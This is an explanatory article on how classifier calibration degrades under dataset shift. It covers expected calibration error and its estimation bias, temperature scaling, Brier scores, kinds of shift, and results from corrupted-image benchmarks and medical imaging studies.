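# How classifier calibration degrades under dataset shift

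## What calibration is and what a shifted test set changes

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an image or a document, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most modern classifiers also output a probability for each class, and people use these probabilities to make decisions. For example, a radiologist may take a second look at any scan on which the top probability is low. Calibration is the agreement between these probabilities and how often the classifier is right. If a well-calibrated classifier gives its answer a probability of 80% on each of a hundred scans, about 80 of the answers should be correct. Researchers usually check calibration on test data from the same source as the training data. In use, the data often come from a different source, such as another camera, another hospital or a later year. Any such difference is called dataset shift. Calibration usually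 gets worse under shift, and since 2019 benchmark studies have measured by how much and compared the remedies.

### Mammograms from a new scanner

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, trained a neural network to detect cancer in mammograms. They set its decision threshold on 3,221 British cases from Hologic scanners, at the point where sensitivity (the share of cancers flagged) equalled specificity (the share of healthy cases passed). They then ran it on images from three other makes of scanner. It still ranked cancers above healthy cases about as well as before, but its scores had shifted. On IMS Giotto scanners, Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) was 0.295 at the old threshold. After the researchers mapped the new scores onto the old distribution without changing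 their order, the index was 0.651. So most of the loss came from a threshold that no longer suited the scores. The Giotto images also came from Hungary, so the scanner was not the only difference.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in the British National Health Service. Google's mammography system flagged 10.9% of women for recall on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% on an older one. When the team ran the system silently at two London screening services in 2023, with thresholds based on 2016 data, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The team reset the thresholds after about two weeks. The area under the ROC curve, the chance that a random cancer case scores higher than a random healthy one, was 0.98 in both the old and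 new data. Recall rates are only an indirect sign of lost calibration, since a group of women with more cancer should receive higher scores. But these results show how a system can keep its ranking while its scores shift, because a change can raise all the scores without changing their order.

### Logits, softmax and confidence

For each input, the last layer of a neural network computes one raw number per class. These numbers, the logits, can be of any size and sign. The softmax function turns $K$ logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

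$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence, here 66.5%.

Most current work on calibration starts from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Write $Y$ for the right class, $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. A classifier is then perfectly calibrated if

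$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The probability on the left is taken over a population of inputs and their labels, so a network is calibrated only with respect to a particular population. Changing the population can make the network lose its calibration even if all its weights stay the same.

The definition covers only the top class. A stricter one, which Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, set beside it, covers the full vector of probabilities $f(X)$:

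$$P(Y = y \mid f(X) = p) = p_y \quad \text{for every vector } p \text{ and every class } y.$$

Suppose a classifier outputs "clear" 0.6, "benign" 0.3 and "malignant" 0.1 on each of 1,000 scans, of which 600 are clear, 100 benign and 300 malignant. Its top-label calibration is perfect, since it predicts "clear" at 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. But its full vector is badly wrong, and the error a doctor would care about most is that it gives malignancy a 10% probability when the actual rate is 30%. Researchers still mostly use top-label calibration because inputs are easy to group by a single confidence value, whereas with a thousand classes hardly any two inputs share the same vector. Neither version guarantees that a classifier is useful. If 2% of women have cancer, a program that outputs "no cancer, 98%" for every woman is perfectly calibrated but finds no cancers.

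### Expected calibration error

Even the top-label condition needs an approximation, because confidence is a continuous number and a finite test set rarely contains many predictions at exactly 0.8. The usual approach sorts the $n$ test predictions by confidence into $M$ groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$, or bins. It then compares each group's accuracy with its average confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

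$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

Take 100 predictions in three groups:

| Group | Predictions | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 0.95 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.75 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| Low | 20 | 0.50 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

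The ECE is 0.08, or 8%. Over all 100 predictions, the average confidence is 80% and the accuracy is 74%, so this classifier is overconfident overall. That difference is only 6 points because the low group is slightly underconfident (its confidence is below its accuracy), which offsets some of the overconfidence in the other groups. ECE takes absolute values, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel across groups. ECE also depends on how the predictions are grouped, and the grouping introduces errors of its own. Guo and colleagues used 15 groups of equal width, while Minderer and colleagues used 100 groups with equal numbers of predictions. A reliability diagram plots each group's accuracy against its confidence, and a calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal.

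### Temperature scaling

If a classifier is overconfident by a similar amount everywhere, a single adjustment might be enough to correct it. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p = \text{softmax}(z / T)$$

With $T = 2$, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence drops from 66.5% to 50.6%. With $T = 0.5$, it rises to 86.7%. As $T$ grows, the probabilities approach $1/K$ each, and as $T$ nears zero, the probability of the top class approaches 1. Dividing by a positive number never changes which logit is largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that temperature scaling is the only linear map of the logits that never changes the predicted class.

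To choose $T$, a practitioner needs labelled examples that the network did not train on, the calibration set. The right $T$ minimises the average negative log-likelihood on these $n$ examples,

$$L(T) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \, \text{softmax}(z_i / T)_{y_i},$$

where $y_i$ is the right class of example $i$. This loss is large when the classifier puts little probability on the right class, so confident mistakes cost the most. As Mattei and Loureiro show, it is a convex function of $1/T$, with a single minimum as long as the classifier gets at least one calibration example wrong, and any standard optimiser finds that minimum quickly. If the classifier gets every example right, which can easily happen with a small calibration set, the loss keeps falling as $T$ goes to zero, and the "correction" pushes confidence up towards 100%. Their analysis also gives a useful reading of what the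 fit does. At the best $T$, the loss that the classifier's own probabilities would lead one to expect equals the loss on the calibration set. The fit is thus a match to one particular set of data.

Post-hoc recalibration corrects a trained model's probabilities without changing the model, and temperature scaling is its simplest form. Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of temperature scaling for calibration. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same parameter to test whether a two-class model's probabilities were calibrated.

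The 2017 paper's measurements made it influential. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer LeNet, a network design from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet. The ResNet was more accurate but much worse calibrated. Its ECE was 16.53%, with confidence well above accuracy, against 4.85% for the LeNet. A single fitted temperature reduced the ResNet's ECE to 1.26%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the same correction reduced a 152-layer ResNet's ECE from 5.48% to 1.86%. More elaborate corrections did no better on these image sets and sometimes made calibration worse. A full linear map of the logits, which has 10,100 parameters for 100 classes, raised the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.49%, presumably because it overfitted the 5,000 calibration images. Guo and colleagues linked the overconfidence to network size and weak regularisation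 but did not claim to have shown the cause. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence, and a larger network has more capacity to do so.

This finding was about the networks of that time. Four years later, Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image models and found that several newer families were both accurate and well calibrated before any correction. The 2017 results also assume, as Guo and colleagues stated, that training, calibration and test data all come from the same distribution. Guo and colleagues therefore showed that one temperature works on in-distribution data, but it often fails on shifted data.

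### Kinds of shift

A classifier's data have a joint distribution $P(x, y)$ over inputs and labels, which can be factored in two ways. In $P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$, the first factor is how often each input occurs and the second is how likely each label is for that input. In $P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$, the first is how common each class is and the second is how inputs are distributed within that class. The main kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

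In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y \mid x)$ does not, as when a scanner's image-processing software is updated. Roschewitz and colleagues simulated an update that sharpened the mammograms, and the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed immediately, although the women and their diagnoses were the same. Testing on the blurred and noisy photographs in many benchmarks is also called covariate shift.

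In label shift, $P(y)$ changes and $P(x \mid y)$ does not: pneumonia looks the same on a chest X-ray in two hospitals, but one has far more of it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, worked with X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of films showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Under pure label shift, Bayes' theorem gives the size of the effect:

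$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) \, \frac{P_{\text{new}}(y)}{P_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

An X-ray with a 50% chance of pneumonia at the Mount Sinai rate has only about a 2.3% chance at the NIH rate, so even a classifier with perfect probabilities at Mount Sinai would be far off at NIH. Zech and colleagues found errors of this kind when they measured the slope of observed frequency against predicted probability, which is 1 for a calibrated model. The slope was 0.047 for a network trained on Mount Sinai films and tested on NIH films, and 10.4 for one trained on NIH films and tested on Mount Sinai films. Prevalence probably does not explain all of the error, because the sites differed in other ways too. Mount Sinai's patients were 16 years older on average, and each site had its own method of deriving labels from radiology reports.

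The third possibility is a change in the labelling rule, $P(y \mid x)$, so the same image now has a different right answer. For example, Kelly and colleagues found that their system's sensitivity was 0.541 when they counted as cancer everything that doctors found within 39 months of the scan, but 0.913 when they counted only cancers that the screening round itself had caught. The images and the scores were the same in both calculations. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, define a task as the distribution $P(y \mid x)$, which makes a new labelling rule a new task. This shift is also the hardest of the three to notice, since it does not show up in unlabelled images.

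Real shifts often combine several changes. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses eight image classification tasks with natural shifts. In four of them, the class frequencies change together with something else, such as the scanner, the patient population or the location of a wildlife camera. A benchmark that only blurs photographs doesn't include these combined shifts.

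### Inputs that belong to no known class

Under all of these shifts, each input still belongs to one of the classes that the classifier knows, as a rotated 7 is still a 7. An input can also belong to none of the classes, as when a network that sorts digits receives a picture of a letter. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested both situations in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, whose benchmark set off much of the later work. Because the letters had no right class, they could not compute accuracy or its gap from confidence, and could report only how confident and how spread out the predicted probabilities were. The study of calibration under dataset shift deals with the first situation, in which accuracy falls but can still be measured.

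Ovadia and colleagues expected accuracy to drop on degraded inputs, but hoped uncertainty would rise with it, so that ECE stayed roughly the same. In the ECE example of 100 predictions, suppose a new scanner cuts the right answers in the three groups from 45, 18 and 11 to 35, 12 and 8, so that accuracy is now 55%. If the confidences don't change, ECE rises from 8% to 25%, and the hospital can't tell from the output that anything is wrong. If confidence instead falls to match accuracy in each group, averaging about 55%, the hospital can see from the confidences that the classifier has become less reliable before any biopsy results arrive, and can send more of the scans to a radiologist.

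## How calibration error is measured when accuracy falls

In the example of the new scanner, ECE rose from 8% to 25% because confidence stayed the same while accuracy fell. Real measurements are harder to interpret because ECE is estimated from a finite test set, and the error in that estimate depends on the classifier's accuracy. Shift lowers accuracy, so some or all of a measured rise in ECE can come from estimation error rather than worse calibration. Researchers want to know the true calibration error, which is the average gap, over the whole population, between a prediction's confidence and the actual chance that a prediction at that confidence is right.

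### Gaps that cancel inside a group

ECE uses the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, so overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a group. Suppose a group holds 50 predictions at 72% confidence, of which 31 are right, and 50 at 78%, of which 44 are right. The accuracies are 62% and 88%, so the first set is overconfident by 10 points and the second is underconfident by 10 points. But the group's average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so it adds nothing to ECE.

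*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that with unlimited data, grouping predictions never raises the measured calibration error and usually lowers it. For any choice of groups, Kumar, Liang and Ma can construct data on which the grouped error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. The effect is less extreme for real classifiers but still seems to matter. On 25,000 ImageNet photographs, they measured a network whose confidences they had already corrected with Platt scaling, a close relative of temperature scaling. The error (here the root mean square of the gaps) was about 0.02 with 15 groups and at least twice that with finer groups. Some of this increase may be sampling error, which also grows with the number of groups.

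### Gaps that come from chance

A fair coin rarely lands heads exactly 50 times in 100. In the same way, a perfectly calibrated group of predictions almost always shows some gap, and because ECE takes absolute values, these chance gaps add up. Minderer and colleagues worked out the size of this error for the squared gap in one group. Let $A$ be 1 if a prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, let $C$ be its confidence, and let the group hold $n$ predictions. The measured squared gap then exceeds the true one, on average, by

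$$\frac{1}{n}\bigl(\mathbb{V}[A] + \mathbb{V}[C] - 2\,\text{Cov}[C, A]\bigr).$$

$\mathbb{V}[A]$ equals $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the group's accuracy. This variance is largest at 50% accuracy and zero at 0% and 100%. $\mathbb{V}[C]$ is the spread of confidences within the group, which is small if the group is narrow. The covariance lowers the error when the more confident predictions in a group are right more often, because a sample with unusually high accuracy then tends to have unusually high confidence too, and the gap between the two varies less.

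In the simplest case, all the confidences in a group are equal and match its accuracy. The last two terms are then zero, and the error in the squared gap is $\alpha(1-\alpha)/n$. The average absolute gap, which is what ECE uses, is about 0.8 times the square root of this:

| Predictions in the group | Average gap at 95% accuracy | Average gap at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| 400 | 0.9% | 2.0% |

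If shift lowered the accuracy of a classifier's groups of predictions from 95% to 50%, its measured expected calibration error (ECE) would more than double even if it stayed perfectly calibrated, because the sampling error in each group's accuracy is largest at 50%. The increase is greater when the shifted test set is smaller than the clean one. Minderer and colleagues used 100 groups throughout, which put 400 predictions in each group on their 40,000 clean ImageNet images but only 100 on ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set of 10,000. These sampling errors are large relative to the ECE they measured. For example, one of their networks had a total ECE of 1.85% on clean images after temperature scaling.

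They also showed that the number of groups can determine whether more accurate networks appear better or worse calibrated, even when the predictions are the same. They took a family of ResNets that differed in size and in the amount of pretraining, applied temperature scaling, and plotted ECE against classification error on ImageNet. The points lay close to a straight line, but whether it sloped up or down depended on the number of groups. Using more groups leaves fewer predictions in each, which raises the ECE estimate most for the least accurate models and so tilts the line upwards.

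Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the total effect by simulation. They fitted smooth curves to the outputs of ten trained image classifiers, which let them calculate the true error, and then drew artificial test sets from the curves. Groups with equal numbers of predictions gave estimates closer to the true error than groups of equal width, because networks trained on small images put most of their predictions near 100% confidence and leave the lower equal-width groups nearly empty. In a further simulation, they found that detecting a true error of 2% takes more than 10,000 examples, and that with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% can be detected reliably. They also used the usual ECE, with 15 groups of equal width, to choose the best of three recalibration methods for each of the ten classifiers, and it identified the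 best method for only three of them.

### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, averaged over $N$ test examples:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(p_{ik} - y_{ik}\bigr)^2,$$

where $y_{ik}$ is 1 if $k$ is the right class of example $i$ and 0 otherwise. For the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the score is 0.18 if the first class is right and 1.02 if the second is. Readers should check which version a paper uses. Roschewitz and colleagues use this one, while Ovadia and colleagues also divide by the number of classes, which makes their scores on ImageNet a thousand times smaller. Studies of language models often score only the confidence in the answer against whether the answer was right.

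The Brier score mixes calibration with other things, and a standard decomposition separates them:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution} + \text{reliability}.$$

Uncertainty is how variable the outcomes are before any prediction. Resolution is how far the outcome rates in different groups of predictions differ from the overall rate, so it is higher when a classifier separates easy cases from hard ones. Reliability measures calibration error as the average squared gap between predicted and observed rates, so despite its name, lower is better. Separating the terms requires grouping the predictions, so the estimate of reliability has the same problems as ECE.

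The 100 scans from the earlier example show how the parts move. Take the top-label version of the score, and assume that all predictions in a group have the same confidence. With the old scanner the groups were right 90%, 60% and 55% of the time, and with the new one 70%, 40% and 40%:

| | Old scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.192 | 0.248 |
| Resolution | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| Reliability | 0.009 | 0.070 |
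| Brier score | 0.175 | 0.295 |

The Brier score rises by 0.120, and about half of that (0.061) comes from worse calibration. Most of the rest comes from higher uncertainty, because accuracy fell from 74% to 55%. In the version that covers all classes, uncertainty depends only on the class frequencies, so blurring the images does not change it, and lower accuracy mainly reduces resolution. In both versions, the Brier score can get worse under shift even if calibration does not.

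Unlike ECE, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has the lowest possible expected squared error, 0.21, while a forecast of 90% has 0.25. The negative log-likelihood, which temperature scaling minimises, is also proper.

ECE isn't a proper scoring rule, because a useless forecast can have a perfect ECE. The program that outputs "no cancer, 98%" for every woman has zero calibration error because it always predicts the class frequencies. Suppose a hospital recalibrates its classifier for the new scanner by giving every scan a confidence of 55%. ECE falls to zero, but a radiologist can no longer use the confidences to decide which scans to check. Giving the three groups their actual accuracies of 70%, 40% and 40% also brings ECE to zero. The Brier score,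 for which lower is better, distinguishes the two corrections, with 0.248 for the first and 0.225 for the second.

Proper scores also have weaknesses. Ovadia and colleagues note that log-likelihood can put too much weight on very small probabilities. If a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.1%, the negative log-likelihood for that example is 6.9, compared with 0.4 at a probability of 66.5%. The Brier score, by contrast, barely distinguishes a forecast of 2% from one of 0.1%, although that difference is important for a rare cancer.

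### Corrected estimators

If the sampling error in each group is roughly known, the obvious fix is to subtract it. Meteorologists had done this for the reliability term by 2012, and Kumar and colleagues brought the estimator to machine learning. For the squared error, it is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\left[\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}(B_m)\bigl(1 - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)}{|B_m| - 1}\right].$$

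If a group has 100 predictions at 50% confidence and 54 are right, the squared gap is 0.0016 and the correction is 0.0025, so the group contributes −0.0009. Another group may contribute a positive amount, and over many groups the chance gaps largely cancel. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed is proportional to the number of groups for the uncorrected estimate, but only to its square root for the corrected one. The correction does not account for gaps that cancel inside a group. It also has no simple equivalent for the absolute gaps in ordinary ECE. The usual approach there, which *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes, is to redraw each group's accuracy many times from a normal distribution around its observed value, average the resulting ECEs to estimate the excess, and subtract it. Both corrected estimates can be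 slightly negative.

Roelofs and colleagues propose a different estimator, the monotonic sweep. It starts with two equal-sized groups and adds more as long as accuracy keeps rising from each group to the next. In their simulations, it had less bias than the subtraction method for realistic miscalibrated networks, but more for perfectly calibrated ones. They picked the right recalibration method with it in seven of the ten cases. I would be careful about using it on shifted data, though, because it relies on more confident predictions being right more often, which they justify for test data from the training distribution. A corruption that produces confident mistakes could break this assumption.

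Other estimators don't use groups. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, use the fact that the expected value of any proper loss splits into a calibration error and a remainder that no recalibration can remove. The calibration error is therefore the amount by which the best possible recalibration would lower the expected loss. They fit a recalibration on four fifths of the test set, measure how much it lowers the loss on the remaining fifth, and repeat this until each fifth has been held out once. An imperfect recalibration lowers the loss by less than the best one would, so on average the estimate is at or below the true calibration error. They also extend the method from squared to absolute gaps and split the estimate into overconfident and underconfident parts.

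The tests used predictions from real classifiers with redrawn labels, so the true error was known. For the absolute error with two classes, most estimators that fit and measure on the same data were too high on 69% to 98% of the draws, compared with 13% to 34% for the variants of V-ECE. With more classes, a kernel estimator, which replaces groups with smooth averaging, was too high on 99% of the draws. V-ECE tended to be too low, typically recovering about 72% of the true absolute error. Plain ECE with 15 equal-sized groups was statistically tied with V-ECE in the two-class case. The classifiers used tabular data, many were already well calibrated, and none of the tests involved shift. Where shift makes the true error much larger, sampling error matters less, and I expect the choice of estimator to matter less too.

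### Comparing classifiers that differ in accuracy

Even when measured exactly, expected calibration error (ECE) depends on accuracy as well as confidence. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns every answer the same confidence $q$ and is right a fraction $a$ of the time, so its ECE is $|a - q|$. If two overconfident models both give every answer 90% confidence, the more accurate one has the lower ECE, although their confidence is identical. Across 40 comparisons of language models, the larger one model's advantage in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other's (the correlation between the differences was −0.67).

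They equalise accuracy before comparing calibration, either by keeping only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, or by reweighting one model's right and wrong answers until its accuracy matches the other's. After this adjustment, the model that had looked better calibrated often looked worse. But the adjusted number is no longer a calibration error in the usual sense. A model that is 80% confident and right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but reweighting it to 60% accuracy produces a gap of 20 points. For a single classifier under increasing shift, the unadjusted ECE is more relevant because it captures the failure to lower confidence as accuracy falls. The adjustment is more useful for testing whether one method beats another because of its confidences or only because it makes fewer mistakes. Minderer and colleagues use a simpler method, plotting calibration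 error and classification error together. They found that the set of models that no other model beat on both measures rarely changed with the choice of estimator.

### What to report together

Results should list accuracy first, since every other number depends on it, followed by average confidence minus accuracy, with its sign. The true calibration error can never be smaller than the size of this difference, a fact Afrin and Shihab (2026) use in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. Computing the difference doesn't require grouping predictions, so chance affects it much less than it affects ECE. For a calibrated classifier at 50% accuracy, the difference is typically about 0.4 points on 10,000 predictions. In the scanner example, it is 25 points after the shift, the same as ECE, because all three groups are overconfident.

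ECE is worth reporting with equal-sized groups, a correction for sampling error, and the same number of groups and test examples at every level of shift. A useful baseline is the ECE that a perfectly calibrated classifier would get by chance. A simulation can estimate it by keeping the classifier's confidences, marking each prediction right with a probability equal to its confidence, computing ECE, and repeating this many times. If the measured ECE is no higher than most of the simulated values, it is not evidence of miscalibration.

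Finally, an evaluation should include at least one proper score, so that an uninformative method can't rank first. Afrin and Shihab, who studied language models that grade answers, used the Brier score and log-likelihood as their main measures and ECE as a secondary one. Their test sets had 24 items in four groups. With six items, a perfectly calibrated group with 50% accuracy shows an average gap of about 16 points between confidence and measured accuracy.

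## Calibration on increasingly corrupted inputs

Much of the evidence on calibration under shift comes from tests that artificially distort the same test images, for example by adding noise or blur at several strengths. Each image keeps its label, so researchers can compute accuracy and ECE at each strength while everything else stays the same.

### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the distorted image sets that most of these studies use. For ImageNet-C, they took the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and wrote programs for 15 types of corruption:

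| Category | Types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Most corruption types imitate something that happens to real photographs. Gaussian noise appears in low light, for example, and zoom blur occurs when a camera moves rapidly towards an object. Each of the 15 main types has five severities, from barely noticeable to strong enough to hide the object, so there are 75 corrupted copies of the validation set. The programs also add some variation at a fixed severity, so the fog, for example, differs between images. CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning,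 because a method tuned on the main 15 would look more robust than it is. They also discourage training on the corruptions.

Severity levels are comparable only within one corruption type, since fog often hides an object that a change in brightness leaves visible. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore add up a network's errors over the five severities of each type and divide by the errors of AlexNet, a 2012 network. For a 50-layer ResNet, these ratios average 76.7%. On clean images, the ResNet gets 23.9% wrong and AlexNet 43.5%, a ratio of 55%, so the ResNet's advantage is smaller on corrupted images. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the errors that corruption adds to the clean error rate, the ResNet did slightly worse than AlexNet, at 105%. Calibration studies usually average ECE over all types at each severity without this adjustment, so an average for severity 3 mixes corruptions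 that have little effect with others that ruin the image.

Calling these tests covariate shift assumes that corruption leaves the right label unchanged. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) use CIFAR-10-C to test which properties of a trained network predict its loss of accuracy. They use "covariate shift" as a working term without testing the assumption, and they limit their claims to controlled image changes, "not distribution shift in general". The assumption matters for calibration because strong blur can remove the detail that separates two breeds of dog. The recorded label stays the same, but nobody could be sure of the breed from the blurred image, so a calibrated classifier would have to divide its probability between the two.

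### What Ovadia and colleagues compared

Hendrycks and Dietterich scored accuracy. Ovadia and colleagues used the same corruptions to measure calibration, and added handwritten digits, text and advertising data. They compared seven ways of producing probabilities:

- a plain network with ordinary softmax outputs
- temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on held-out clean data
- a deep ensemble of ten networks, which start from different random weights and train separately, and whose probabilities the method averages
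- dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units on every run, here also at test time, and averages the probabilities over many runs
- stochastic variational inference (SVI), which learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value, then draws weights from these ranges and averages the resulting probabilities
- last-layer dropout and last-layer SVI, which apply the same two ideas to the final layer only

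The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. An ensemble of ten needs ten times as much as a single network, both to train and to use. Dropout and SVI took 128 runs per image on CIFAR-10, while their last-layer versions repeat only the last layer and add little computation. Except on ImageNet, Ovadia and colleagues tuned every method to maximise log-likelihood on held-out clean data, so the comparison shows how methods tuned on clean data behave on shifted data.

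| Data | Network | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | LeNet | growing rotation or sideways movement |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 20-layer ResNet | 16 corruption types at 5 severities |
| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes | 50-layer ResNet | the same 80 combinations |
| 20 Newsgroups, online posts sorted by topic | small recurrent network | posts on ten topics absent from training |
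| Criteo, 37 million records of online ads | three hidden layers | random replacement of category values |

The benchmark has 80 corrupted copies of each image set, rather than 75, because its 16 corruption types include Gaussian blur from the extra set. For ImageNet, that comes to four million test images.

### Results on images

On MNIST, accuracy fell by about the same amount for every method as the digits were rotated or translated, but their Brier scores diverged. SVI had the lowest accuracy on clean digits and by far the best Brier score under strong shift, mainly because its confidence was lower and it made fewer high-confidence errors. Under shift, nearly every method except the plain network had a better Brier score than temperature scaling. The rotation test is flawed because a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. The methods also ranked differently on the larger data sets.

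The table gives the main results in percent. For each method, half of the shifted test sets had an ECE above the median, and a quarter had one above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10: median | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | ImageNet: median | ImageNet: upper quartile | Criteo: median | Criteo: upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 | 9.7 | 13.5 |
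| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 | 11.3 | 14.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 14.1 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 | 8.5 | 11.6 |
| SVI | 6.4 | 18.7 | not run | not run | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| Last-layer dropout | 13.6 | 29.2 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 10.0 | 13.6 |
| Last-layer SVI | 13.5 | 27.5 | 10.6 | 14.8 | 12.7 | 16.2 |

Temperature scaling reduced calibration error on both image sets, but by a smaller proportion where the error was highest. On CIFAR-10, it cut the median ECE by about 60% and the upper quartile by less than 40%. On ImageNet, it cut them by about 30% and 20%. Ensembles did better, especially on ImageNet, where their upper quartile of 5.3% was below the plain network's lower quartile of 5.7%.

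Sampling error is too small to explain these increases. With 15 groups, a perfectly calibrated classifier with 50% accuracy would show an ECE of about 1.5% by chance on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images and about 0.7% on ImageNet's 50,000. Sampling error could explain small differences between methods, such as the one between dropout and ensembles in the CIFAR-10 medians.

Temperature scaling helped much less by the Brier score. Its median on corrupted ImageNet was 0.726, compared with 0.733 for the plain network and 0.667 for the ensemble. The paper's formula divides by the number of classes, but scores this large are possible only without that division. Using one temperature for all images lowers confidence without making the network better at separating hard images from easy ones, whereas the ensemble was also more accurate.

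An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as a single network, so its advantage could come from size alone. Ovadia and colleagues checked this by doubling the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks, and the larger networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated at medium and high severities. Ensembles kept improving up to 50 members, but five were enough for most of the gain.

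### Severity and type of corruption

The quartiles mix mild and severe corruptions. Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, separated them by reusing the predictions that Ovadia and colleagues had published. Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, ran a similar test on CIFAR-100-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-100, with a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. The table gives the average ECE over all corruption types, in percent:

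| Network and data | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-layer ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.6 | 9.8 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 23.6 | 31.5 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 10.8 | 15.7 | 19.0 | 22.6 | 26.7 | 33.0 |
| The same transformer after temperature scaling | 9.4 | 13.9 | 16.8 | 19.9 | 23.6 | 29.3 |

ECE rises at every step in all three rows, and the last increase is the largest. The two uncorrected networks start 6 points apart on clean images and end within 2 points of each other. Temperature scaling removed little of the transformer's calibration error, even on clean images. Chakraborty and colleagues say this is because the gap between confidence and accuracy varies across confidence levels. On clean images, the gap was largest for the least confident predictions, and a single temperature cannot correct those without disturbing the rest.

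Krishnan and Tickoo also computed the rank correlation between severity and ECE, which is 1 if ECE rises at every step. On ImageNet, it was 1 for every method in the 2019 comparison except ensembles, for which it was 0.6. So the ensemble's ECE must have been lower at some severity than at a milder one, which can happen if a model is underconfident to begin with. The correlation depends only on the order of the values, so it would be 1 even if ECE rose by a tenth of a point per step.

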